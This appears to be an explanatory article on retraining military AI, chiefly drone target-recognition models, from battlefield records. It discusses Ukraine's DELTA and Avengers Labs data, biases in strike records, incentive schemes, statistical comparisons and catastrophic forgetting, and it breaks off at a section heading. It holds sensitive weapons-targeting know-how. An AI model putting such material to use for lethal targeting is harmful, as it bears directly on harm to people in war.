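# Automated updating of military AI from battlefield results

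## How armed forces learn in war and where software updates fit

Automated updating of military AI uses records of missions and strikes to change the software that runs drones, sensors and targeting tools. Most of this work is less automated than it sounds. In nearly every known case, engineers retrain the software between missions and then send out a new version. Very few weapons, if any, update themselves without human help. Armed forces hope that these updates will help them learn faster, and that faster learning will win battles. Critics ask what happens when new versions arrive faster than anyone can check them.

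Automated updating combines the study of how armed forces change during war with machine learning. Both subjects are older than the idea of combining them. In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the target-recognition software in South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile learned from more than 800,000 image frames. Such training produces a model, a very large set of numbers that the software uses to turn a camera image into an answer such as "tank, 90 per cent likely". Engineers can change how the weapon behaves by changing these numbers, without changing its hardware.

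### Adaptation, innovation and the quick decision

Adaptation is a change a force makes during a war to how it fights, in response to events in that war. Scholars usually contrast it with innovation. Bassoli (2022), in *Frank G. Hoffman, Mars Adapting*, explains that the historian Williamson Murray placed innovation in peacetime and adaptation in wartime, a division that the American military theorist Frank Hoffman disputes. In The Strategy Bridge's *Learning in Conflict #Reviewing Mars Adapting*, the Dutch army officer Martijn van der Vorm writes that scholars also tend to see innovation as coming from the top and adaptation as coming from the field.

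Neither distinction is sharp. Van der Vorm (2023), in *The crucible of war*, a doctoral thesis on Dutch and British forces in Afghanistan, points out that new technology must be proven and refined in real fighting, and that fighting in turn drives the search for new technology. Software updating can involve both innovation and adaptation. A force that wants to send its drones a new model every fortnight needs data links, test sets and a means of delivery. Building these in peacetime is innovation in Murray's sense, while sending out each new model during the war is adaptation.

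Speed within a single engagement is a separate matter. An engagement is one encounter with an enemy or target, such as a drone strike, an interception or a mine search. The usual model of how a person acts during one is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. A pilot sees an aircraft turn, uses training and experience to work out what the turn means, chooses a response, flies it, and then observes the new situation. The side that completes the loop faster leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. In *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era*, the retired Australian general Mick Ryan calls the loop the best-known adaptive cycle in military writing.

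Much military software exists to speed up that loop. Wood and colleagues describe decision-support systems that sift raw intelligence for the observe and orient steps, then rank courses of action for the decide step. A force can make decisions faster this way without adapting. If tomorrow's drone carries the same software as today's, it will make the same mistakes.

Boyd seems to have meant more than speed. Chet Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil sketch of the loop into a computer graphic in 1995, writes in *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (Slightly East of New, 2025) that Boyd had used the phrase for years, almost always in forms like "operating inside their OODA loops", but defined it on paper only in his last briefing, finished in January 1996. That briefing starts from an "implicit repertoire", the stock of practices that people can carry out without stopping to think,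 and considers where it comes from and how people add to it as circumstances change. On this reading, the loop covers learning between fights as well as choice within them. Most people who cite it, however, mean the quick decision, which should be kept separate from adaptation. *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt, makes the same distinction and describes an advantage that comes from changes across a whole force between engagements.

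### From one soldier to a whole force

Organisational learning is the process of turning what individuals find out into the shared practice of a whole institution. Van der Vorm writes that people pick up much of what they know on the job without putting it into words, and can pass it on to whoever works beside them. To spread further, this knowledge has to be made explicit through discussion, instruction or a written manual. He also cautions that learning does not guarantee better performance, and this applies to software too. An organisation can learn the wrong lesson, or the enemy can change and make the right one obsolete.

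Frank Hoffman (2021), in *Mars Adapting*, divides wartime learning into four steps. Suppose that drone crews in one brigade, who have only a camera and a screen and no clever software, start to miss enemy vehicles under a new kind of camouflage net. In the first step, which Hoffman calls "inquire", the crews notice a gap between what they expected and what they got, because scouts report trucks along a road where the drones find none. In the second step, "interpret", they compare recordings, see that the net breaks up a truck's outline but leaves its wheel tracks visible, and begin to search for tracks. They need nobody's permission for that, and a lesson can easily remain one unit's habit.

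In the "investigate" step, a headquarters above the unit runs trials with a captured net, tries other cameras and heights, and decides whether the whole institution should act. If so, the institution moves to "integrate and institutionalize" the change by rewriting the manual and the training course, and buying a better camera if there is one.

Hoffman calls the four steps the Organizational Learning Cycle, as Kuehn (2021) explains in *Adaptation and the School of War*. Hoffman uses a separate term, Organizational Learning Capacity, for an institution's ability to learn, which he traces to four attributes: leadership, organisational culture, mechanisms for learning and mechanisms for spreading what someone has learned. An after-action review, in which a unit goes back over what it did, is a learning mechanism, while doctrine and training courses spread the result. Two armies could follow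 the same four steps on paper but differ greatly in how often a lesson gets through all of them.

The studies that van der Vorm reviews found that troops in Iraq and Afghanistan shared fixes through informal networks, but reluctance and bureaucratic inertia higher up kept those fixes from passing reliably between units or from one rotation to the next. When a task force breaks up at the end of its tour, its knowledge can be lost. In *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?*, Argyris and Schon describe the same loss in civilian firms, where only certain individual "carriers" hold a new understanding and the firm loses it when they leave.

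Armed forces tend to be slow to apply the lessons they retain. StrategyPage's *Book Review* reports that adaptations took 18 to 24 months to reach the battlefield in Hoffman's four American cases. In *The American Wolf Packs*, Hoffman (2016) counts six months between an admiral's order for submarines to hunt in groups and the first such patrol.

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris distinguished single-loop learning, which adjusts a routine within an organisation's existing norms, from double-loop learning, which challenges the norms themselves. Leaders generally accept single-loop changes, but double-loop changes are much harder. According to The Strategy Bridge, for example, it took outside pressure for the US military to buy mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq. Training a drone's software to find trucks under nets is single-loop learning, because it makes the drone better at hunting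 trucks without addressing whether that is a good use of the brigade's drones.

### The update loop

The same brigade might instead use a drone with an onboard recognition model. The model marks vehicles in the video, and once the operator has chosen one, it can steer the drone through the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. At least one Ukrainian manufacturer, TAF Drones, offers a module for this final stretch. If the enemy then hangs up the new nets, the model could fail to recognize a truck under them, and the drone would fly over it.

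The update loop should stop this from happening again by repeatedly recording results, judging them, changing the software, testing it and sending it back to the force. The recorded results, called outcome data, show what a system did in an engagement and what followed. They include the video, the model's scores, the position and the time. A miss is hard to record because the software gives no alert. The truck might have scored 30 per cent, for example, which was below the level at which the model reports a vehicle. Somebody has to find out some other way, perhaps from a scout or a second drone, that a truck was there.

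An analyst then judges why the model failed. The cause may be a flaw in the model, but it may also be fog or a dirty lens, and retraining cannot fix a dirty lens. If the model was the cause, the analyst outlines and labels the truck in each frame. If the drone had struck something, this stage would also include battle damage assessment, which is judging what a strike hit and how badly.

Engineers mix the newly labelled frames with older training images and retrain the model. A training program runs the images through the model, compares each answer with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the answers improve. The model learns to recognise netted trucks through these adjustments, without anyone writing a rule about nets. Because the same numbers also help it recognise everything else, the model can lose old abilities as it gains new ones, a fault called catastrophic forgetting.

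The engineers test the new model on netted trucks that were not in the training images. They then run a regression test, which checks that the updated system still does what the previous version did correctly. This drone must still recognize bare trucks and tanks, and still ignore objects such as a hay wagon under a tarpaulin. If the model passes, the force can make a staged release, sending the update to a few units first and to the rest only if it works. Eventually the enemy finds a countermeasure, a change that cancels or weakens the advantage, perhaps a different net, and the brigade starts recording misses again.

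The stages of a software update match Hoffman's cycle fairly well. Recording corresponds to inquiry, judging to interpretation, and changing and testing the model to investigation. The big difference is in the last stage, because institutionalising a lesson the old way requires thousands of people to read, practise and remember it, while a software release does it by copying a file.

### Four kinds of change

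People use the word "update" for changes that work in different ways. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and that writers should say exactly which system they mean. It also helps to say exactly which kind of update one means.

The simplest update is a new setting or library entry. A technician could lower the drone's reporting level from 50 per cent to 25, and the truck that scored 30 would now appear on the screen, but so would many bushes. The model itself does not change. Electronic warfare uses something similar called a threat library, a stored list of known enemy signals that a receiver compares with what it picks up. When a new radar appears, specialists add an entry, as air forces have done for decades.

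In the drone example above, engineers retrained the model. People choose the data, start the training, read the test results and decide whether to release the new version. This allows at least the opportunity for human review, in which people with the authority to stop an update examine it before it is used. Retraining by engineers is the usual arrangement among AI systems that change between missions. Ukraine's sea drones are similar in the most important respect, because people made the changes, whether they retrained a model or rewrote code by hand. Clark and colleagues report that teams of operators and technologists reworked the boats' autonomy between engagements, using data from each one.

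With automatic retraining and release, nobody works on the individual update. A program gathers the new frames, labels them, retrains the model, tests it, and sends it to every drone if the scores clear a pass mark. Engineers wrote the program and set the pass mark, perhaps months earlier, but nobody looks at the new version before the drones use it. Civilian companies run similar pipelines for tasks such as filtering spam, but few weapons, if any, get their models this way.

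Online learning goes further by removing the release step, so the model keeps changing while it is in use. Two drones that took off with identical software could land with different software because their sensors recorded different things, and whatever one drone's model learned would stay on that drone unless somebody copied it to the other. Here too there are few known military cases, if any, although some video-tracking programs update their representation of a target from frame to frame and discard it when tracking ends.

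Manufacturers' language can make online learning sound more common than it is. The German firm Helsing has tested software called Centaur, which flew a Gripen fighter in mock combat with a human supervisor on board. The company says Centaur can learn decades of air combat in 24 hours, but that combat is simulated. Software that learns very fast in a simulator may not learn at all once it is flying. Similarly, a drone may be able to finish an attack without an operator but be unable to learn from it.

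### The promise and the worry

The case for automated updating rests on the problems with relying on people to pass on lessons. A new model reaches every drone that can download it at once, so a brigade that has never encountered the new net can benefit from another brigade's experience with it. The lesson also stays in the model when the crews who first encountered the net rotate home. Clark and colleagues add that a force gains a lasting advantage if it can field its next change before the enemy has countered the last one, whereas a brilliant decision helps one unit only briefly. Ryan also wants to combine AI with new learning processes to make adaptation faster and better.

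Critics worry that a force could change without anyone having examined the change. In Hoffman's cycle, people can reject a lesson before it reaches the whole force. Automatic release removes that review, and an engineer with an hour to approve a new model may provide it in name only. Wood and colleagues describe a related pressure on people who command groups of autonomous aircraft. As combat speeds up, the human starts to look like a "temporal bottleneck", and it becomes tempting to give that human less to do. A person who reviews updates could also be seen as a bottleneck.

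The change is also hard to see, even for someone who looks. An officer can read a new manual and object to a paragraph, but a new model is a set of altered numbers whose effect shows only in what the drone does. If the test didn't include hay wagons, a crew may launch a drone that identifies hay wagons as trucks, without anyone in the chain of command having decided that it should.

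## Recording an engagement and judging what happened

The update loop starts with a record of the engagement. Besides the video, a drone strike usually leaves telemetry, the readings the drone sends back about itself, such as height, battery charge and radio signal strength. The crew adds a report of what they meant to hit and what they think happened. An analyst may need all of these to explain a miss. Jamming is the likely cause if the radio signal faded over the last kilometre, but if the signal held and the picture stayed clear, the analyst has reason to suspect the recognition model or the pilot.

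Most public evidence about engagement records comes from Ukraine, much of it from the Ukrainian government, which wants allies and companies to value its data.

### What DELTA collects

DELTA is Ukraine's battle-management system, a shared digital map that troops open on a laptop, tablet or phone to mark enemy positions, plan missions and report results. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* that more than 8 million new objects appear on the map each month and that the system handles more than 75,000 video streams a day. Over one year, it collected 820,000 reports on the results of engagements, almost 240,000 of them about enemy personnel.

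In early 2026 a new DELTA module, Mission Control, replaced two paper forms. Units now enter their drone missions and results directly, and commanders from company level up to the General Staff see them on a dashboard. This helps an update loop because a program can search the entries without anyone first having to type up a paper form.

Official totals for DELTA may not all count the same thing. In August 2024 a deputy defence minister, Kateryna Chernohorenko, said the system had helped destroy 4 million enemy objects and generated more than 35,000 reports a month (Interfax-Ukraine, *Ukrainian military destroys 4 mln enemy objects worth $15 bln*, 2024). At that rate, with one object per report, 4 million would take about nine years. A later statement by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*, gives just over half a million verified targets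 in a year. Chernohorenko's figure may have included objects that troops had only seen and marked, which she put at 600,000 a month.

The newer figures are more clearly defined but still not quite consistent. The ministry counts 105,798 confirmed drone hits in January 2026 and 200,218 in June. If the monthly total rose evenly, those six months would contain about 918,000 hits, more than the 820,000 engagement reports for a whole year. Perhaps one report can cover several hits, or the two figures count different things. Anyone who wanted to train or test software on these records would need to know why the figures differ.

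### From footage to labelled frames

Some frames are hard for annotators, the people who label footage for training, to classify. A burnt-out tank still looks like a tank, so annotators need a rule about whether to label it as a target. If two annotators follow different rules, the model will be trained on contradictory labels.

Avengers Labs, which the British government calls Avengers AI Labs, is the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's platform for training models on labelled frames. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes a set of 5 million frames, mostly from DELTA, that the ministry keeps adding to. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets, including the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers.

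Ukraine has far more drone footage than labelled frames. The Ministry of Defence's five million labelled frames would run for about 46 hours at 30 frames a second. They come from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to the ministry's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*, so an average flight supplied a few hundred frames at most. OCHI, another Ukrainian system, which brings the feeds of many drone crews onto one screen, had collected more than 2 million hours of footage by December 2024 and was adding over six terabytes a day, according to Gizmodo's *Ukraine Is Using Millions of Hours of Drone Footage to Train AI*. There is little reason to label all of it, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

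Private firms also sell labelled footage. The American company Enabled Intelligence offers more than half a million hours of drone footage from Ukraine, labelled for aerial objects, vehicle types and activity on the ground, according to DefenseScoop's *Data from half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage* (2026). The firm's chief executive did not disclose where the footage came from, Ukrainska Pravda reports in *Over half a million hours of drone footage* (2026). A customer would want to know the footage's source and age, because footage from 2023 shows few of the cages, nets and decoys that a drone would encounter in 2026. A model trained mostly on old footage could perform badly at the front even if it scored well on old test images.

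The Ukrainian ministry says that the system it trained on the Avengers frames detects 70 per cent of all enemy targets in real time. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025) gives the same percentage for "unique units", with an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. That phrase may mean that each vehicle counts once, however many frames it appears in. If so, a tank that the software missed in 99 frames and found in the hundredth would count as detected. Neither account gives the rate of false alarms, and a model could find nearly all the tanks by wrongly marking many other objects as tanks too. The percentage may also not cover all targets, because somebody must count the ones the software missed, and that count would leave out any that were hidden too well for the annotators to see.

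As far as the ministry describes it, most of the Avengers material shows what targets look like. It is not outcome data in the full sense, because a frame with a box around a tank can train a model whether or not anyone attacked the tank. DELTA also holds the strike reports, but the ministry has not described how it links them to the frames or whether anyone relabels the video after a failed strike.

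### Who may train on the data

Ukraine restricts access to its battlefield footage because it could reveal where its troops fly from and how they fight. According to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI*, developers submit their training code to a secure platform, which runs it on the data so that they don't handle the raw material themselves.

On 24 August 2026 Britain signed an agreement that made it the first foreign partner of Avengers Labs, and a month later its defence ministry invited companies to apply. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that Ukraine had shared combat data with allies before but had never given another country access to the training platform. Up to 12 British firms work inside the secure perimeter and cannot download the frames. Ukraine anonymises the data and delays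 its release to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

Both precautions can make the data less useful for updating models. If the enemy changes its camouflage during the delay, a British firm will be training its model on the old camouflage. Anonymising may also remove the place and the unit, which an engineer would need to work out whether a model fails mainly in one sector or with one kind of crew. The ministry has not published how long the delay is or which details it removes.

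More than 30 Ukrainian firms already train models on Avengers Labs, and troops use three of the resulting products in combat, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform* (2026). British plans are at an earlier stage. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* describes a pilot project that uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cable into a sensor for guarding military bases. This is a good use of the data, but it has little to do with changing a weapon between missions.

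A government-backed defence technology cluster built Ukraine's second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, with the American software company Palantir. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reports in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that it opened in January 2026 to help developers of interceptor drones, which hunt other drones, and that only Ukrainian firms could use it, mainly because the data was so sensitive. By June more than 100 firms had access, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom holds ordinary and thermal video of aerial targets in different weather and at different times of day. This variety matters because a Shahed at noon is a dark shape against a bright sky, while at night a thermal camera may pick up little more than its hot engine.

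*Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), published in October by the state-owned outlet Sputnik, reports that the Russian defence ministry has opened a similar store of processed combat video to drone developers, and that more than 40 organisations have joined. The footage comes from first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through the onboard camera, and from other types. The ministry did not give the size of the store or mention any labels. Seven months earlier, in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026), Samuel Bendett, a Russia specialist at the American research organisation CNA, described Russia's battlefield data systems as a "patchwork" that mostly served higher commands. The same article says that Russia had relied on Western servers and so had trouble saving footage from all its drones. The new service may have solved some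 of these problems, but Sputnik's report is weak evidence that it has.

### Deciding whether a strike worked

An attack drone's video ends when the drone is destroyed, so the last frame may show a truck filling the picture but not whether the warhead went off. Battle damage assessment therefore usually depends on another source, often a second drone watching from above.

American doctrine separates physical damage from functional damage, and both from the effect on the larger system that the target belongs to. A truck with a burnt cab has physical damage. If it can no longer drive, the damage is functional too. The effect on the enemy's supply system may still be small, because soldiers can unload the truck and carry the shells forward on motorcycles. An assessor can often judge physical damage from a single image, but judging the effect on the supply system might take weeks of watching the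 road.

The best measure for updating software depends on which part of the weapon the engineers want to improve. If a guidance model steers a drone into the right truck but the warhead fails to explode, the strike has failed even though the guidance worked. An engineer who records that flight as a failure will be trying to correct a model that made no mistake. The opposite happens when the model steers towards a bush and the pilot takes over and hits the truck, because the report will show a hit even though the guidance failed.

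DELTA's published totals are too coarse to show what happened to each target. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework*, gives a single figure of more than 130,000 targets destroyed or damaged in two months, about a quarter of them enemy personnel. This figure counts a tank with a broken track the same as one that burned out. The later monthly totals also include strikes on shelters, where the video may show a collapsed roof but not who was underneath. The underlying reports may well be more detailed, and engineers would need that detail to update the AI.

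### What the record leaves out

Selection bias arises when the cases that get into a record differ systematically from the ones that don't. In combat the missing cases are often the failures. A drone that hits its target without being jammed sends back good video to the end, while a jammed drone may send back nothing after the first minute. A drone shot down by the enemy is lost along with its memory card. An enemy can also corrupt the data on purpose, but these gaps occur even when it doesn't try to.

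Missing records can make a better version look worse. Suppose that a brigade launches 100 drones with its old software. Jamming cuts off 40 of them, which leave no usable record, and 36 of the other 60 hit their targets. The recorded hit rate is 60 per cent, but the true rate is 36 per cent. Engineers then make the software more resistant to jamming. Of the next 100 drones, 80 leave a record and 44 hit their targets. The true hit rate has risen to 44 per cent, but the recorded rate has fallen to 55 per cent because the records now include difficult flights that would previously have been missing. An engineer who looked only at the records would withdraw the better version.

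The remedy is to count every launch, including those with an unknown result. Mission Control could make this possible in Ukraine because it records how units use their drones as well as what they hit. But the totals the ministry publishes from DELTA include only confirmed hits, so nobody can calculate a hit rate from them.

They contain no count of harmed civilians either. A crew that mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army truck will probably report a vehicle hit, because the strike looked successful from the air and nobody can check on the ground in enemy-held territory. Even a crew that later suspects the mistake has little reason to report it. If an annotator then labels the lorry "military truck" and an engineer adds the frame to the training set, the next model will be more likely to repeat the mistake.

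It is also hard to decide who or what should get credit for a strike. If a tank loses a track to a mine, a first drone sets its engine on fire, and a second drone drops a grenade through the open hatch, each of the three crews could reasonably claim the tank. The software's share is even harder to work out, because a person chose the target, the model steered for only the last few hundred metres, and the mine had already stopped the tank. Comparing software versions over many strikes helps only if the comparison is fair. A new version often goes first to the most experienced crews, who would have hit more targets with the old version too. Assigning versions to crews at random would remove this bias, but a commander may not want to give the weaker version to a crew in a hard fight.

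### When the count becomes the goal

People also change what they record when something depends on it. The standard military example is the American body count in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, had brought quantitative management methods from Ford to the Pentagon. Captured ground meant little in the war, so the number of enemy dead seemed a more convincing measure of progress. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, writes that units exaggerated the number and played down their own losses to please their superiors. General Douglas Kinnard later found that only 2 per cent of American commanders thought the body count an effective measure of success.

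Gallitelli also points out that the count could not measure how determined the Viet Cong were to go on fighting, which would have been true even without the false reporting.

Ukraine's points scheme, known as ePoints or the Army of Drones bonus, guards against false reports better than the body count did, because a strike has to be confirmed in DELTA before the unit gets points, which it can exchange for drones and other equipment. Units earn points for confirmed strikes on personnel, vehicles, weapons and shelters, and for shooting down enemy drones. Under rules the ministry announced in 2025, units can also earn points for supply missions with ground robots and for spotting targets more than 20 kilometres beyond the line of contact, with extra points if somebody then hits the target.

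The scheme is useful because it sends equipment to units that use it well and gives tired crews a reason to upload their video. Without that incentive, DELTA would hold much less outcome data. But crews earn points for hits, so they have much less reason to document a miss. The scheme can also change what they shoot at. Some soldiers complained to the BBC in 2025 that units were claiming each other's hits, or striking already disabled vehicles, to collect more points. Video confirmation can't prevent strikes on disabled vehicles, because the drone really does hit the vehicle.

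The points for reconnaissance and supply look like an attempt to reward useful work that a count of strikes would miss. Each added task needs a point value, though, and no list of tasks can cover everything a commander wants. For example, a drone that spends the day over an empty road so that infantry can move safely might earn no points.

Points can affect software as well as crews. An engineer who chooses between two targeting models by the points they would have earned will pick the one that favors high-scoring targets, even if other targets matter more to the battle. There is no public evidence that Ukraine selects models this way. The points are more likely to distort software indirectly, by influencing which targets crews attack and therefore film.

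The points also make trends hard to interpret. Confirmed hits nearly doubled between January and June 2026. Ukraine may have been flying more or better drones, but Mission Control also came into use in early 2026, and easier reporting would raise the number of recorded hits even if actual hits stayed the same.

### How many engagements a comparison needs

Suppose every launch is in the database, every result is recorded correctly, and crews get their software version at random. The old version hits half the time, and the engineers believe the new one hits 60 per cent of the time. To rule out luck, they still need more engagements than most people would guess.

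Two conventions set the standard of proof. At 5 per cent significance, a comparison of two equally good versions will wrongly report a difference only 5 times in 100. At 80 per cent power, a real improvement of the expected size will show up 80 times in 100. The number of engagements needed for each version, n, is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. The square brackets contain the random scatter in the results. For 50 and 60 per cent the scatter is 0.25 + 0.24 = 0.49, the squared difference is 0.01, and n comes to about 385. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the improvement roughly quadruples the work.

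| Old hit rate | New hit rate | Engagements per version |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |
| 50% | 70% | about 90 |
| 50% | 80% | about 36 |
| 10% | 70% | about 7 |

A brigade that flies 20 engagements in an operation would therefore need about 20 operations with each version to confirm a rise in hit rate from 50 to 60 per cent. If the new version hit 12 times out of 20 in a single operation, its true hit rate could plausibly lie between 39 and 78 per cent. If the true rate had risen from 50 to 60 per cent and each version flew one operation, the new version would still score fewer hits than the old one about one time in five.

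The brigade would need fewer engagements if it relied on its old records. If it knew the old version's hit rate exactly, it would need only about 194 engagements with the new version. But that assumes the old version would still do as well today, and the enemy may have changed its nets or jammers since those records were made.

Even 385 is too low, because the formula treats each engagement as independent. Twenty strikes in one operation share the same weather and jammers, and often the same crews, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of engagements in each operation and r is the correlation between them. With 20 engagements per operation and a modest correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The brigade would then need about 1,120 engagements, or 56 operations, for each version.

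Updating after each operation can still make sense when the expected improvement is large, as in the last row of the table. If a new net has cut the hit rate to 10 per cent and the retrained model brings it back to 70, a handful of strikes will show the improvement, though the formula is only rough for such small numbers. So few strikes can't reliably show a small improvement, and a force that releases a new version after every operation and keeps whichever scored best will often pick one that was only lucky.

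Pooling results across the whole force makes it much easier to collect enough engagements to compare two versions of the software. Ukraine recorded more than 6,600 hits a day in June 2026. If all those drones had carried one of two versions of the same software, a few hours would have given 385 engagements for each, but the hits came from many kinds of drone with different software or none, which leaves far fewer for any one comparison. Engineers can also run a new model on thousands of stored frames in an afternoon to see whether it recognises trucks better, but they need more flights to find out whether the drones hit more of them.

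## Turning battlefield results into a changed model

Once the new frames have labels, engineers can use them to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that control how strongly each detail in a picture affects the answer. Even a small recognition model has millions of weights.

### One training step

The gap between the model's answer and a frame's label is the error. The training program works out how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. Together, these rates of change make up the gradient. The program then moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error:

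new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the error

In symbols:

θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the old weights, θ′ the new weights, L the error and ∇L its gradient. The learning rate, η, sets the length of the step. Too large a rate makes the weights overshoot and can make the model worse, while too small a rate makes training needlessly slow. A training run repeats the step many times on small batches of frames.

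The error is measured only on the frames in the batch, so the step will change a weight to suit netted trucks even if recognising tanks depends on that weight. The choice of examples therefore matters a great deal.

| Method | What it needs | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on old and new data | The whole archive and a lot of computing power | Slowest, and slower as the archive grows | The update comes too late |
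| Fine-tuning on recent data | The current model and some new labelled frames | Fast, because there is little data | The model loses old abilities |
| Reinforcement learning from outcomes | Many attempts, each with a score | Fast in a simulator, slow with real drones | The score rewards the wrong thing |
| Federated training across many machines | Labels and computing power in every unit | Limited by the radio links | One unit's lesson gets lost in the average |
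| Online learning | Computing power on the drone and a way to judge results there | Can change the model during a mission | Nobody checks the change before use |

Full retraining uses old and new examples together, so the model keeps training on everything the archive covers. Fine-tuning continues training the current model on recent examples. It is the obvious choice for a brigade that needs a new model within days, but it is also the easiest way to cause catastrophic forgetting.

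### How a model forgets

A very simple model might have only three weights, one for each sign that an object is a truck: a sharp vehicle outline (0.9), a cloth-like texture (0.2) and wheel tracks (0.1). The model adds the weights of the signs it detects, and the drone reports any object that scores at least 50 per cent. A bare truck on a paved road shows only the outline and scores 90 per cent. A hay wagon under a tarpaulin shows only the cloth-like texture and scores 20 per cent. A truck under a net shows the texture and tracks but scores only 30 per cent, so the drone misses it.

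Engineers then fine-tune the model on netted trucks alone, with 100 per cent as the correct score. If the error is half the square of the gap between the model's score and the correct one, the gradient for both the cloth and tracks weights starts at −0.7. A learning rate of 0.25 therefore raises each weight by 0.175 in the first step. The outline weight doesn't change, because the net hides the outline and so that weight didn't contribute to the error.

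| Training steps | Cloth weight | Tracks weight | Netted truck scores | Hay wagon scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 65% | 38% |
| 2 | 0.463 | 0.363 | 83% | 46% |
| 3 | 0.506 | 0.406 | 91% | 51% |
| Many | 0.550 | 0.450 | 100% | 55% |

After three training steps, the drone reports hay wagons as trucks. Every cloth-covered object in the new frames was a truck, so nothing in those frames kept the cloth weight low during training. Stopping after one step would have avoided the mistake, but the engineers would have had to test the model on hay wagons to know that.

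Forgetting can be much worse when an update adds whole new categories. Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this on radar signals, with funding from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. A network that recognises radar signals could do some of the work of a threat library, but engineers would have to train it on each new signal instead of adding an entry to a list. The researchers divided 54 types of signal into ten groups and trained a network on one group after another. They measured its performance with the F1 score, which falls both when the network misses a type of signal and when it labels another signal as that type.

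When the network trained only on each new group, its F1 score across all 54 types ended at 0.4 per cent. Retraining on all the data so far gave 69.8 per cent. The score fell so low because the second group contains no signals from the first, so the network can reduce its error by never giving any of the old answers. Fine-tuning on netted trucks would rarely do so much damage, because "truck" is still a correct answer.

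Radar images of targets pose a similar problem. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) addresses the harder case of learning a new target type from only a few examples. This case is likely in war, because a force may want to recognise a new enemy vehicle after imaging it once or twice.

### Replaying old examples

The simplest remedy is replay, mixing some old examples into the new training data. In the three-weight model, adding hay wagons with a correct score of zero would lower the cloth weight to 0 and raise the tracks weight to 1. The model would then score both the wagon and the netted truck correctly.

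Rabie and colleagues kept 5,120 old radar samples, little more than 1 per cent of the training data. Replay raised the final F1 score from 0.4 to 33.1 per cent when the network trained on each new sample once, and to 40.5 per cent when it trained on each one five times. Their best combination of methods reached 48.2 per cent, still far below the score from full retraining. Storing more samples did not reliably improve simple replay, so memory wasn't the only limit on performance.

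Replay requires permission to keep the old data as well as space to store it. British firms at Avengers Labs cannot download Ukraine's frames, so they can replay them only inside the secure platform. *P-SER* (2026) presents a method for radar target recognition that stores no old examples and improved accuracy and stability on simulated and measured data. But in the 54-signal comparison, the best method that kept no old data reached only 8.3 per cent, even with five passes. That method used a frozen copy of the old model as a teacher and penalised the new model for giving different answers.

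### Protecting important weights

Another remedy adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to earlier tasks. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation. *SynSAM*, a paper on medical image analysis, gives the formula as

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ ÷ 2) × Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

L_new is the error on the new data. For each weight i, the formula squares the difference between its current value, θᵢ, and its value before the update, θᵢ,old, then multiplies the result by Fᵢ, an estimate of how much the old task depended on that weight. Σ adds up the results for all the weights. The engineers choose λ, which sets the strength of the whole penalty.

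A penalty strong enough to prevent all forgetting can also prevent learning. Suppose the cloth weight in the three-weight model has an importance of 4 and the tracks weight an importance of 1. With λ at 1, training on netted trucks ends with the netted truck at 69 per cent and the hay wagon at 28, so the drone gets both right. With λ at 10, the netted truck never gets above 38 per cent, and the drone still misses it.

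The radar experiment shows when this method helps. The researchers tried one network that chose among all the signal types at once and another that had a separate set of outputs for each group and was told which group a signal came from.

| Training method | One choice among all types | Group known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| Penalty on important weights | 0.4% | 51.3% |
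| Replay | 33.1% | 59.1% |
| Retraining on all data | 69.8% | 68.1% |

The penalty more than doubled the score when the network was given the signal's group, but it had no effect when the network had to choose among all types. A receiver that picks up an unknown radar in combat usually has to choose among all types. The tests were also easier than battlefield conditions in some ways, because all the signals were synthetic, every label was correct, and the researchers told the system when a new group had arrived.

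### Freezing the core and adding a memory

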